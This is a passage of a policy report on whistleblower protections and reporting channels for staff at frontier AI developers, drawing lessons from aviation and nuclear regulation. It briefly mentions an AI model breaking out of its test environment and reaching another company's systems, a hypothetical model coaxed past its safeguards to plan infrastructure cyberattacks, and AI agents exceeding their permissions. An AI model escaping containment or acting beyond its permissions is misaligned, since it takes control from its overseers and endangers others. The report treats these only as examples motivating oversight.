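# How industry and government can build reporting channels and legal protections for AI whistleblowers

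## What AI whistleblowing is and which disclosures the law already protects

AI whistleblowing occurs when someone who learns through their work of wrongdoing or danger at a company that builds artificial intelligence reports it to someone able to act on it. The whistleblower may be an engineer, a safety tester, a contractor or a former employee. They may use an internal channel, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or the board, or report externally to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislator. Public debate centres on frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Their staff test these models and are the first to see the results.

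Official definitions are often narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) describes whistleblowers as employees who report their employers' misconduct or illegal activity. It is unclear whether this includes someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that each agency defines "whistleblower" to suit its own work. The GAO report mostly uses "disclosers" instead.

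Leaking differs from whistleblowing mainly in who receives the information. A leaker gives confidential material to a journalist or posts it online, and usually loses legal protection by doing so. Christopher Wylie, for example, told the press how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosure set off federal inquiries, but he also risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements, as Katyal recounts in the law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The main statutes that cover AI staff do not protect public disclosure. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, advises against seeking such protection and calls it unprecedented in the United States, although the Congressional Research Service lists a 1980 statute that protects school employees who bring an asbestos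 problem to public attention.

An employee who quits and explains why in an open letter may alarm the public without giving evidence to any authority. A law against dismissal offers them little protection because they have already left, but a contract they signed when joining or leaving the company can still bind them.

A duty to report incidents, by contrast, falls on the company itself, and in the United States that duty is limited. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal requirement that a developer disclose dangerous model behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data is breached. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing, with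 no breach and no injured customer, may not have to disclose it publicly. In that case, people outside the company may learn of the result only from an employee.

### Four points every protection law must settle

A whistleblower law has to specify whom it covers, what they may report and to whom, and what they can recover if their employer retaliates. Retaliation is any harm done to someone because they made a report, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of equity. A protected disclosure is a report that meets the law's requirements for what it contains, who receives it and what the reporter believed.

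The federal statute for defence contractors, *Contractor employees* in the U.S. Code, is a fairly complete example of a whistleblower law. It protects employees of companies that hold contracts or grants from the Department of Defense or NASA, along with subcontractors' staff. They may report gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs), law enforcement, courts, and managers whose job is to investigate misconduct, but not journalists. An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. If the agency refuses, or 210 days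 pass without an order, the employee can sue and ask for a jury.

Other federal laws handle the same points very differently. The deadline for a retaliation claim ranges from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under other laws, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the House of Representatives on whistleblowers. One statute for intelligence staff forbids retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief.

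### Belief, proof, contracts and pay

A law that protected only correct reports would protect few whistleblowers, since nobody can be certain in advance that they are right. Most modern statutes therefore require a reasonable belief, meaning one that a person with the same knowledge could have held. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model under evaluation might break out of its test environment, as one did in 2026 when it reached the systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Under a reasonable-belief standard, the employee's legal position would have been the same if the model had not broken out.

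Most American employment is at will, so an employer may dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. OpenAI did not need a good reason to dismiss her unless a statute or contract protected her objections.

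If a statute did cover them, the outcome could depend on the burden of proof. Under the contributing-factor test, the employee only has to show that the report played some part in the punishment. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. One federal statute in the Congressional Research Service collection explicitly allows an employee to meet the first step with circumstantial evidence, by showing that the manager knew of the report and that the punishment soon followed. In a case like the January dismissal, the timing, "within weeks", would be important evidence. California goes further and presumes retaliation when the employer acts within 90 days of a protected report, a rule that Ganz and Koch recommend to other legislatures. Neither rule helps a person whose report was not protected, and an objection to a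 risky launch may well be unprotected.

Contracts can keep people from speaking up in the first place. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when every fact in it is public, and OpenAI's exit agreements of that year would have imposed one for life. Courts will often refuse to enforce an agreement that stops someone from reporting to the government, but the employee may not know that. Specialists told GAO that unenforceable agreements deter people anyway, as does the cost of a lawyer to interpret them. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, said that some agreements require employees to tell the company about any contact with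 law enforcement, which gives the company time to prepare its answers.

AI companies pay staff partly in shares or options that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years, so a dismissed employee can lose whatever has not yet vested. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Even vested shares can be hard to sell at a private company, where staff often have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. The same guide concludes that courts will probably count lost equity as recoverable pay, but few statutes mention it. Dismissed staff on employer-sponsored visas may also have to leave the country before their case is heard.

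### Dangerous but not illegal

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has legislated industry by industry, often after a scandal. Railway workers and food packers therefore have their own protections, but the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that technology workers have none of their own. Many of the existing laws protect only people who report a violation of law. That works tolerably in an industry with extensive rules, where most serious dangers break one of them, but AI does not have such rules yet.

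Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical case. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model, with some coaxing past its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its staff think are easy to evade, publicly misrepresents the test results and releases the model. When an employee confidentially reports the results to a government agency, the company fires them. Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse.

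The company in their example lied, and a false public statement about safety may be a deceptive trade practice. An employee who reasonably believes that it is one can claim to have reported a violation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a harder case with no lie to report, in which tests show that a model gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon and the company deploys it anyway. The danger is greater than in most reports of lawbreaking, but an employee who could find no broken rule would have had no claim under California's general whistleblower statute.

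American law already protects federal employees and the staff of defence contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if they can't point to a broken rule. Most reformers want the same protection for AI workers. The wording also gives employers some protection. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude fears about highly speculative future harms, "for better or worse", and some of the gravest concerns about advanced AI are of that kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers, but only when they report catastrophic risks. A federal bill with the broader "substantial and specific" standard is still before Congress.

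### What the general laws still cover

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the law that matters for most people at frontier developers. It protects public and private employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a breach of any federal, state or local rule, whether they report it to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. It applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job. This matters for safety testers, whose employers might otherwise argue that they were only doing their work. A California workplace notice, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also lists unsafe working conditions, but it refers to employees' own health and safety, so a model that endangers other people would not qualify on that ground. However, § 1102.5 protects more disclosures whenever legislators give AI companies a new duty, because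 staff can then report breaches of that duty.

A few states protect more than reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York, and LawAI points to Illinois, which protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In other states, a dismissed employee may be able to sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a doctrine that judges developed case by case. Employees can't easily rely on it because even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply it.

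Securities law can protect employees who report a danger if the company has deceived investors about it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of the securities regulator's rules, as two whistleblower lawyers explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). In *Whistleblower Protections*, the advocacy group Encode also lists the False Claims Act among usable federal laws. That act concerns fraud against the government, so it might apply to a developer that won a public contract with invented test results. Neither law protects employees who report a danger that the company has described honestly.

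The contractor statutes look more promising because they list danger as a separate ground for protection. The defence statute has a civilian counterpart, the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*. Both require reports of mismanagement or lawbreaking to relate to a government contract or grant, but neither states that requirement for reports of danger. Read literally, they would protect an engineer at a company with one federal contract who reported a danger in an unrelated consumer product. *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, an official summary from the Small Business Administration's Office of Inspector General, describes the civilian law as covering disclosures "about a Federal grant or contract", which would exclude that engineer. An AI employee would be unwise to risk a career on the wider reading. The defence statute also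 excludes anything learned while serving an intelligence agency.

Whether the law protects a disclosure can depend as much on who receives it as on what it is about. The FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI, so it makes sense to report a false safety claim there. But GAO found that the FTC has no power to protect people who report to it, and that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, cannot take up complaints over disclosures to the FTC. Those people must rely on state law.

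Trade-secret law has the same gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the disclosure is made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who shows a regulator the evaluation results for a lawful but dangerous model could therefore be sued for disclosing trade secrets, as well as fired.

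### Why companies and governments need each other

An AI company has the test results, the model and the people who can explain both, which is most of what a whistleblower's report draws on. It also writes the contracts and runs the internal reporting channel, and it can often fix a problem before an agency could open a case. But it cannot credibly police its own retaliation against whistleblowers. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew the terms it had set for departing employees, but LawAI observes that the law that had allowed it to propose them did not change for OpenAI or any of its competitors.

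Governments can grant immunity from trade-secret claims, void a contract, compel documents and fine an employer, none of which a company's promise can do. But they lack visibility into AI systems and often the expertise to judge them. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI reports to have access to technical experts, and warn that an agency without them may respond weakly. Katyal started from the same imbalance of knowledge and concluded that, because legislators were reluctant to act, accountability would have to come largely from inside private industry. One of the tools she proposed was whistleblower protection, although the state has to enforce it.

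Companies have reason to fear a law that protects every disclosure about a frontier model. A rival could hire one engineer and acquire the secrets legally, and public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. LawAI therefore suggests that protection for reports of danger could be limited to those made to a designated government office able to handle secrets safely. Companies would benefit because employees with a safe official route have less reason to call a newspaper. But employees would lose protection if the office ignored them and they went to someone else.

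Whistleblowers give agencies information that the agencies would struggle to find alone. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that insiders direct them to the useful documents and explain how a practice works. Since 2007, the Internal Revenue Service has collected about $7.9 billion from cases in which it paid whistleblowers. Both agencies handle reports of financial misconduct, a subject they know and in which they can count the money. An AI office would have neither advantage at first. Agencies also worry about the number of tips they would receive. Two people sent the Commission more than 14,000 in fiscal year 2024.

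Employees want confidentiality most, but it is hard for either side to guarantee. An anonymous tip is safest, but OSHA does not accept anonymous retaliation complaints, because its investigators must examine what the employer did to a particular person. The IRS must by statute keep its informants' identities confidential, so it cannot confirm to the Department of Labor that someone who claims retaliation gave it information. In every annual report since 2021, it has asked Congress to change that rule.

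## Aviation: incident reports shared by airlines, unions and the regulator

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, when it hit the western slope of Mount Weather in Virginia. It crashed 25 nautical miles short of the airport, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975). All 92 people on board died (Werfelman, Flight Safety Foundation, 2024). The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

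Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United shared the details with its own pilots, but there was no system for passing them to other airlines. A law against retaliation would not have helped Flight 514, because the warning had already reached United.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules, licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them, first tried to collect such reports itself. Its programme opened on April 30, 1975, with a wider amnesty than pilots have today. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the same agency that punished violations, and it could protect names only as far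 as the law permitted. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular that launched the programme, acknowledged that fear of enforcement might already be keeping many incidents hidden.

By August 1975 the FAA had agreed to hand the work to NASA, the space agency, which also does aviation research and has no power to discipline pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". Evidently a promise not to punish was not enough while the FAA itself read the reports. NASA researchers who study human error designed the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the FAA agreed to fund it, and it opened on April 15, 1976.

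### A report to NASA, step by step

Anyone can file a report online or by post, and NASA has separate forms for controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone operators and general users such as pilots. The form begins with an identity strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Questions about the aircraft, weather and location follow, then space for the reporter's account of what happened.

According to Koteskey's NASA presentation *ASRS Reporting*, an expert analyst reads every report within three to five days, looking first for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards. NASA sends reports of crimes, with names attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA. It sends reports of accidents, also with names attached, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates accidents. NASA also passes on urgent hazards promptly, but removes the names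 first.

With any other report, the analyst may contact the reporter for more detail. NASA then stamps the identity strip with the date and mails it back without keeping a copy, so the reporter holds the only proof of having filed. Analysts combine reports of the same event and delete names, airlines and any flight details that could identify someone. NASA publishes a selection of the results in a public database and a monthly newsletter. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

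When a hazard needs fixing, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but cannot order them to act. In one of Koteskey's examples, a pilot warned that a concrete area beside a runway at Los Angeles International Airport looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. NASA wrote to the airport manager in January 2023. The airport replied that the area met standards and that it could not remove the concrete, which was part of a tunnel. But it agreed to enlarge the yellow X on the surface and move it closer to the runway.

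Reporters are protected from the FAA in two ways. The agency may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it can still make a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence provided that:

- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it;
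- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified; and
- the FAA had not found the same person in violation during the previous five years.

A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose therefore keeps the confidentiality of the report but loses the waiver. These terms suit people who report their own honest mistakes. They bind the FAA but not the airline, so a pilot whose airline guesses who wrote a report must rely on other protections.

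NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. It issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. Reports that don't lead to alerts can still reveal patterns. NASA says they contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

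NASA concedes that nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may be right, but the increase could also mean that more was going wrong.

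### The three-party committee

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) involves the employer, unlike the NASA system. An airline, the union for a group of its staff and the FAA sign a memorandum of understanding, and each appoints a member to an event review committee. Employees report safety problems, including their own errors, to the programme. The committee investigates, decides whether to accept each report and agrees on what should happen next.

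The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) defines consensus as voluntary agreement by all the members. Each member must find a decision acceptable in the interest of safety, even if they don't think it is the best one. If the members cannot agree about a report of a possible violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

Since 2018, a federal statute has presumed that reports qualify. The committee must still exclude reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or events outside the person's job, and nearly all reports of intentional violations. It may also exclude someone who keeps making the same mistake. If the committee excludes a report for crime or falsification, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence. After most other exclusions, the FAA can use only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent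 violation, and must investigate for itself.

All the parties give something up:

- **The FAA** takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, even if the report reveals a violation. In return it gets information that it would mostly not have obtained otherwise.
- **The airline** cannot discipline someone on the basis of their report, and it lets a government inspector see its employees' mistakes. It can still act on evidence that it obtained independently.
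- **The union** has to share responsibility for decisions about its own members, including decisions to retrain them or to exclude their reports.
- **The employee** gives up some anonymity, because committee members may see the author's name, and must complete any training that the committee requires. An employee who fails to do so loses the programme's protection.

The arrangement is weaker when the problem is the company's own practices. The committee can recommend a change, but the airline may modify or reject it. If it does, the programme's manager must record the reason in a database that the FAA can ask to see. Any party can withdraw at any time and for any reason, although reports already under review keep their protection.

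Small operators can join through an outside body that helps run the programme. One such body, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, recorded 1,072 reports from 292 participants in the first half of 2025, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that flying may have become safer or that people may have been reporting less.

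An airline can forward copies of its internal reports to NASA. If that option had existed in 1974, United could have used it to get its crew's warning to TWA.

### AIR21 and the right to get a job back

The aviation anti-retaliation statute, known as AIR21, helps employees who have already lost a job for speaking up, which neither programme does. Under the statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, an employer may not dismiss or otherwise penalise someone for reporting an actual or alleged violation of aviation safety rules to the employer or the federal government. The employee has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor and must meet the contributing-factor test. If the complaint succeeds, the department orders reinstatement with back pay and damages, and can add legal costs. It can also order reinstatement before a full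 hearing, and an objection from the employer does not by itself suspend that order. Someone who files a frivolous complaint may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

Pilots mostly use NASA or an ASAP committee to report their own mistakes, before anyone has punished them. AIR21 is for people who have already suffered retaliation for reporting an actual or alleged violation, often someone else's. They must file the complaint under their own names. The pilot who noticed the confusing concrete at Los Angeles might have had no claim under AIR21, since the area met standards.

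For years AIR21 did not cover the people who build aircraft. *Complaints, Investigations, Findings and Preliminary Orders* (2010), from the Code of Federal Regulations, limited the law to airlines and their contractors. Congress added manufacturers and their suppliers in December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Boeing and the staff who certify for the FAA

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets some manufacturers' employees inspect and certify aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing in 2021, about 1,500 engineers did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff. Boeing pays these engineers, but the FAA depends on them to tell it when an aircraft fails to meet the rules.

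In 2009 Martin Bickeboeller, an engineer at Boeing, complained through the company's internal channel that wing and fuselage sections from suppliers of the 787 did not meet Boeing's or the FAA's requirements. By his account, Boeing removed him from the programme before the FAA approved production in 2011, and gave him poor performance reviews. AIR21 did not yet cover him. He took a complaint to the FAA in 2014, and the agency confirmed it and required Boeing to correct the problems. In October 2021 he filed another complaint, alleging repeat violations.

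Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built the aircraft, told the committee's staff of "relentless schedule pressure" and a shortage of skilled workers. Investigators found that a design flaw had contributed to both crashes, so Pierson's account is better evidence of pressure on the factory than of what caused the accidents. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, alleged that the company had concealed flaws in the crew-alerting system from the FAA during certification.

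The FAA's own staff were not necessarily safer complaining to the regulator. *Wicker's Investigation Reveals FAA Failures* reports that a separate Senate inquiry found a management culture at the FAA that punished whistleblowers.

In 2020 the FAA accused Boeing managers of harassing the staff who certify aircraft and threatening to replace them. When a manager in the unit used Boeing's procedure for reporting undue pressure, the company allegedly refused to interview that person for a promotion. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) describes the case.

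### What Congress changed and what reviewers found later

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which extended AIR21 in December 2020, also required the FAA to approve each of these certifying employees itself. The FAA had to assign safety advisers to communicate with them directly, so that the employees could reach the agency without going through their managers. Congress also ordered an independent review of Boeing.

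Employees continued to report pressure. Richard Kucera, who led part of the certifying unit at the engine maker GE Aviation, told the Senate committee's staff that he had found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine and that the company then threatened to fire him. In March 2021 he complained through GE's internal system that his supervisor wanted to hold him responsible for the condition of engines he inspected for the FAA. At Boeing, 35% of respondents to an FAA survey that summer raised concerns about undue influence. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the FAA interviewed only 32 Boeing employees during its investigation and planned to survey all 1,400 in the unit later.

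The review that Congress ordered was far more thorough, with more than 250 interviews at six Boeing sites. The panel reported its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing had reorganised the management of its certifying staff, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but the company could still punish them through their pay or furlough ranking. Some of these staff said their assignments were changed, without their requesting it, after they raised concerns.

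The panel also found that employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the reporting channel Boeing set up in 2019. They preferred to tell their managers, but those reports did not always reach the company's safety system. A manager who decided on pay and promotions might also have to investigate a report from within their own chain of command. Boeing had a three-party ASAP agreement with the FAA and a union in Washington state, but some of its sites had no such agreement. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

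In January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug filling an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed both lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA. In October 2024, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that those processes were ineffective and that the FAA was still struggling with allegations of undue pressure.

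The FAA then found that, between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certifying unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA's own certifying system should have prevented this. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for this and hundreds of quality violations, and said it had used its maximum statutory authority. The 737 MAX crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, by the Senate committee's figures. A fine of $3 million is unlikely to outweigh the pressure to deliver aircraft on time.

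The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to perform specific safety checks in-house for three years from June 2025. Before doing so, it considered whether the company had safeguards against interference (Gill, 2025, *Boeing Gets 3-Year Extension From FAA To Perform Specific Safety Checks In-House*). The inspector general had asked for measurable criteria that Boeing must meet before the FAA returned any powers it had taken back. The FAA gave itself until September 30, 2025 to adopt them, six months after it was due to decide on the renewal, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. In April 2025 the agency was still inspecting every new 737 MAX and 787 itself (Fidelity, *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*).

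### What would carry over to AI

An AI company that discovers a model escaping its test environment is in much the same position as United in 1974. It can warn its own engineers and often doesn't have to tell anyone else, so its competitors may make the same mistake. A confidential system for reporting near misses would be useful, but aviation's system relies on conditions that the AI industry lacks.

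NASA can delete the airline and flight number from a report without making it useless, because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports. At a frontier AI developer, a small team may be the only people who have seen a particular result. An analyst anonymizing that team's report would have to either remove the details that make it useful or leave enough for the employer to guess who wrote it. The problem would be smaller for failures that many companies encounter, such as an AI agent exceeding its permissions.

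AI engineers also have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so the FAA's main incentive would mean little to them. They have more to fear from being fired, losing equity or being sued over a non-disclosure agreement. Only the employer or a law that binds it can protect them from those. ASAP is the better model here because the company agrees not to punish the reporter.

Airline unions help to negotiate that agreement and can object if the company breaks it. AI staff have no comparable unions. The FAA's terms allow a representative of an "employee group" to sit on the committee instead of a union representative. The Boeing panel noted that some non-union employees lacked ASAP and wanted it at every site. An AI company could let its safety staff elect a representative, but the company would employ that person, and no union would defend them if they lost their job.

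The FAA's concessions are valuable because it has detailed rules and can punish people who break them. An AI office without such powers would have nothing to waive, and it could not settle a disagreement between a company and its staff as the FAA's committee member can. A law worded like AIR21 would also protect few AI employees until companies were subject to more AI safety rules. Even an established regulator can be short-staffed. In March 2026 the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general testified that the FAA had too few inspectors to complete all its required inspections, as Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) reported.

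Much of NASA's procedure would work without these conditions. Any trusted body with no power over the reporter could read reports within days, return the proof of identity and warn others who face the same hazard. NASA already helps run a similar system for railways, and people in healthcare, firefighting and cybersecurity have built their own. Cybersecurity is probably the closest to AI, since its practitioners generally need no licence. But an AI version would have to keep detailed accounts of dangerous capabilities out of its public database, so anyone proposing to copy NASA's system must decide who should receive them.

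An AI company could also adopt the Boeing panel's remedies without waiting for a regulator. It could take investigations away from managers in the reporter's chain of command, record concerns that staff raise informally, and tell staff what came of their reports. It could also stop the managers responsible for a launch from setting the pay of the people who test the model. Boeing's certifying staff could still face retaliation through their pay even after the company reorganised their unit.

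But a near-miss system is a poor fit for a company that knows about a danger and launches anyway. NASA would send its alert to whoever could fix the problem, which would be the company that had already decided not to. The company could also reject an ASAP committee's recommendation to delay. An employee of such a company needs to reach someone with the power to stop the launch, and needs protection from the employer afterwards.

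## Nuclear power: a regulator that oversees how plants treat employee concerns

Unlike NASA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can keep a plant shut until its owner fixes a problem. In the 1990s it used that power at Millstone, a three-reactor station in Connecticut, where part of the problem was how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns.

### Four places to take a concern

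An engineer who finds a faulty valve would normally tell a supervisor or log the fault in the plant's corrective action programme, a reporting tool for problems with equipment and procedures. If the supervisor does nothing, or the concern is about the supervisor, the engineer can turn to the employee concerns programme, which takes reports outside the management chain. Every nuclear plant has one, according to the chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, Millstone's later owner (The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021).

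Anyone can also report a concern directly to the NRC. The governing directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), covers any claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the agency regulates, even if the claim is unproven. NRC staff assess the concern and sometimes ask the plant's owner to respond to it. Criminal investigators in the agency's Office of Investigations handle cases of deliberate wrongdoing, including retaliation.

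A worker who has suffered retaliation can file a claim under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (*Employee protection* in the U.S. Code). The section covers employees of licence holders, licence applicants and their contractors, and has covered the NRC's own staff since 2005. It protects people who tell their employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, refuse to take part in one after pointing it out, or testify or assist in official proceedings. The employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, twice as long as under the aviation statute, and must meet the same contributing-factor test. As worded, section 211 is narrower than the NRC's own process, which accepts reports about procedures that are lawful but inadequate. This gap probably matters less in nuclear power than it would in AI, because nuclear power has extensive rules.

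The Labor Department and the NRC can both act on the same case of retaliation. The Labor Department can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, damages and legal costs, but it has no authority over the plant's licence. Under the retaliation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the NRC can fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence, but it leaves compensation to the Labor Department. Congress also barred the NRC from delaying action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation claim is pending, and required it to disregard a Labor Department finding that no retaliation occurred when it decides whether the hazard exists.

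### What the law requires and what the NRC expects

The NRC wants every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. It calls the opposite a "chilled work environment", in which a whole team or shift believes that managers discourage or suppress concerns.

Only part of this is binding. The law forbids retaliation and requires employers to post section 211 in the workplace. NRC rules such as *Employee protection*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also forbid any employment agreement, including a settlement of a retaliation claim, that would discourage someone from giving the agency information. The rest comes from a 1996 policy statement and 2005 guidance, which the NRC describes as its "expectations". Employee concerns programmes are likewise expected but not required.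 Companies follow these expectations largely because the NRC also inspects their plants and controls their licences.

A plant can therefore have a chilled work environment without breaking any rule. In 2026 the NRC found one at Palisades, a closed Michigan plant that Holtec International is preparing to restart. Allegations from people on site had risen from three in 2024 to eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Inspectors who visited that summer concluded that most staff felt free to speak but people in the supply chain and quality assurance departments were hesitant. The hesitancy in quality assurance is particularly worrying because its staff are employed to find faults in other people's work.

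Holtec's own records had contained warnings, and the company's efforts to address them had not worked. But the NRC identified no violation in its letter to Holtec, *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026). It asked the company to respond and said that other safeguards, such as independent checks of the work, gave it confidence in the planned restart. By the end of November, the reactor was fueled and in cold shutdown, a step toward restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

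### Millstone

At Millstone, the NRC made the same expectations conditions for restart. The best-known concern there was about refuelling. The safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed that crews would normally move about a third of the reactor's fuel into the storage pool, but for years they had moved all of it, sometimes long before the required cooling period ended. If the pool's cooling system had failed, the extra heat could have boiled the water. George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, discovered the practice in 1992, and a colleague, George Betancourt, supported him.

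A redacted review in the NRC's records describes how one employee escalated a complaint about the spent fuel. He wrote to an executive that the company's answers were unsatisfactory and that he might "take definitive action, possibly with the NRC". A company task force did not satisfy him either. He then went to the company's internal concerns programme and to the NRC.

Time magazine put the engineers' story on its cover in March 1996. Galatis described subtle harassment and a downgraded performance review. By then the NRC was receiving about 50 allegations a year from Millstone, among the most from any nuclear station, and various problems had shut down all three reactors. A council advising the State of Connecticut criticised both Northeast Utilities and the NRC for failing to respond to employees' concerns "in a timely and appropriate manner".

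In October 1996 the NRC (1996) announced that an independent review had traced the continuing trouble mainly to the work environment and management failures. Under the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), Northeast Utilities could not restart any of the reactors until it submitted a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. It also had to hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan. An earlier order had required a separate team to check the company's repairs to the plant's design and operation.

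The terms of the oversight gave the company little room to choose a friendly auditor:

- The overseer's staff could not have worked directly on Millstone before.
- The NRC had to approve their qualifications and their oversight plan.
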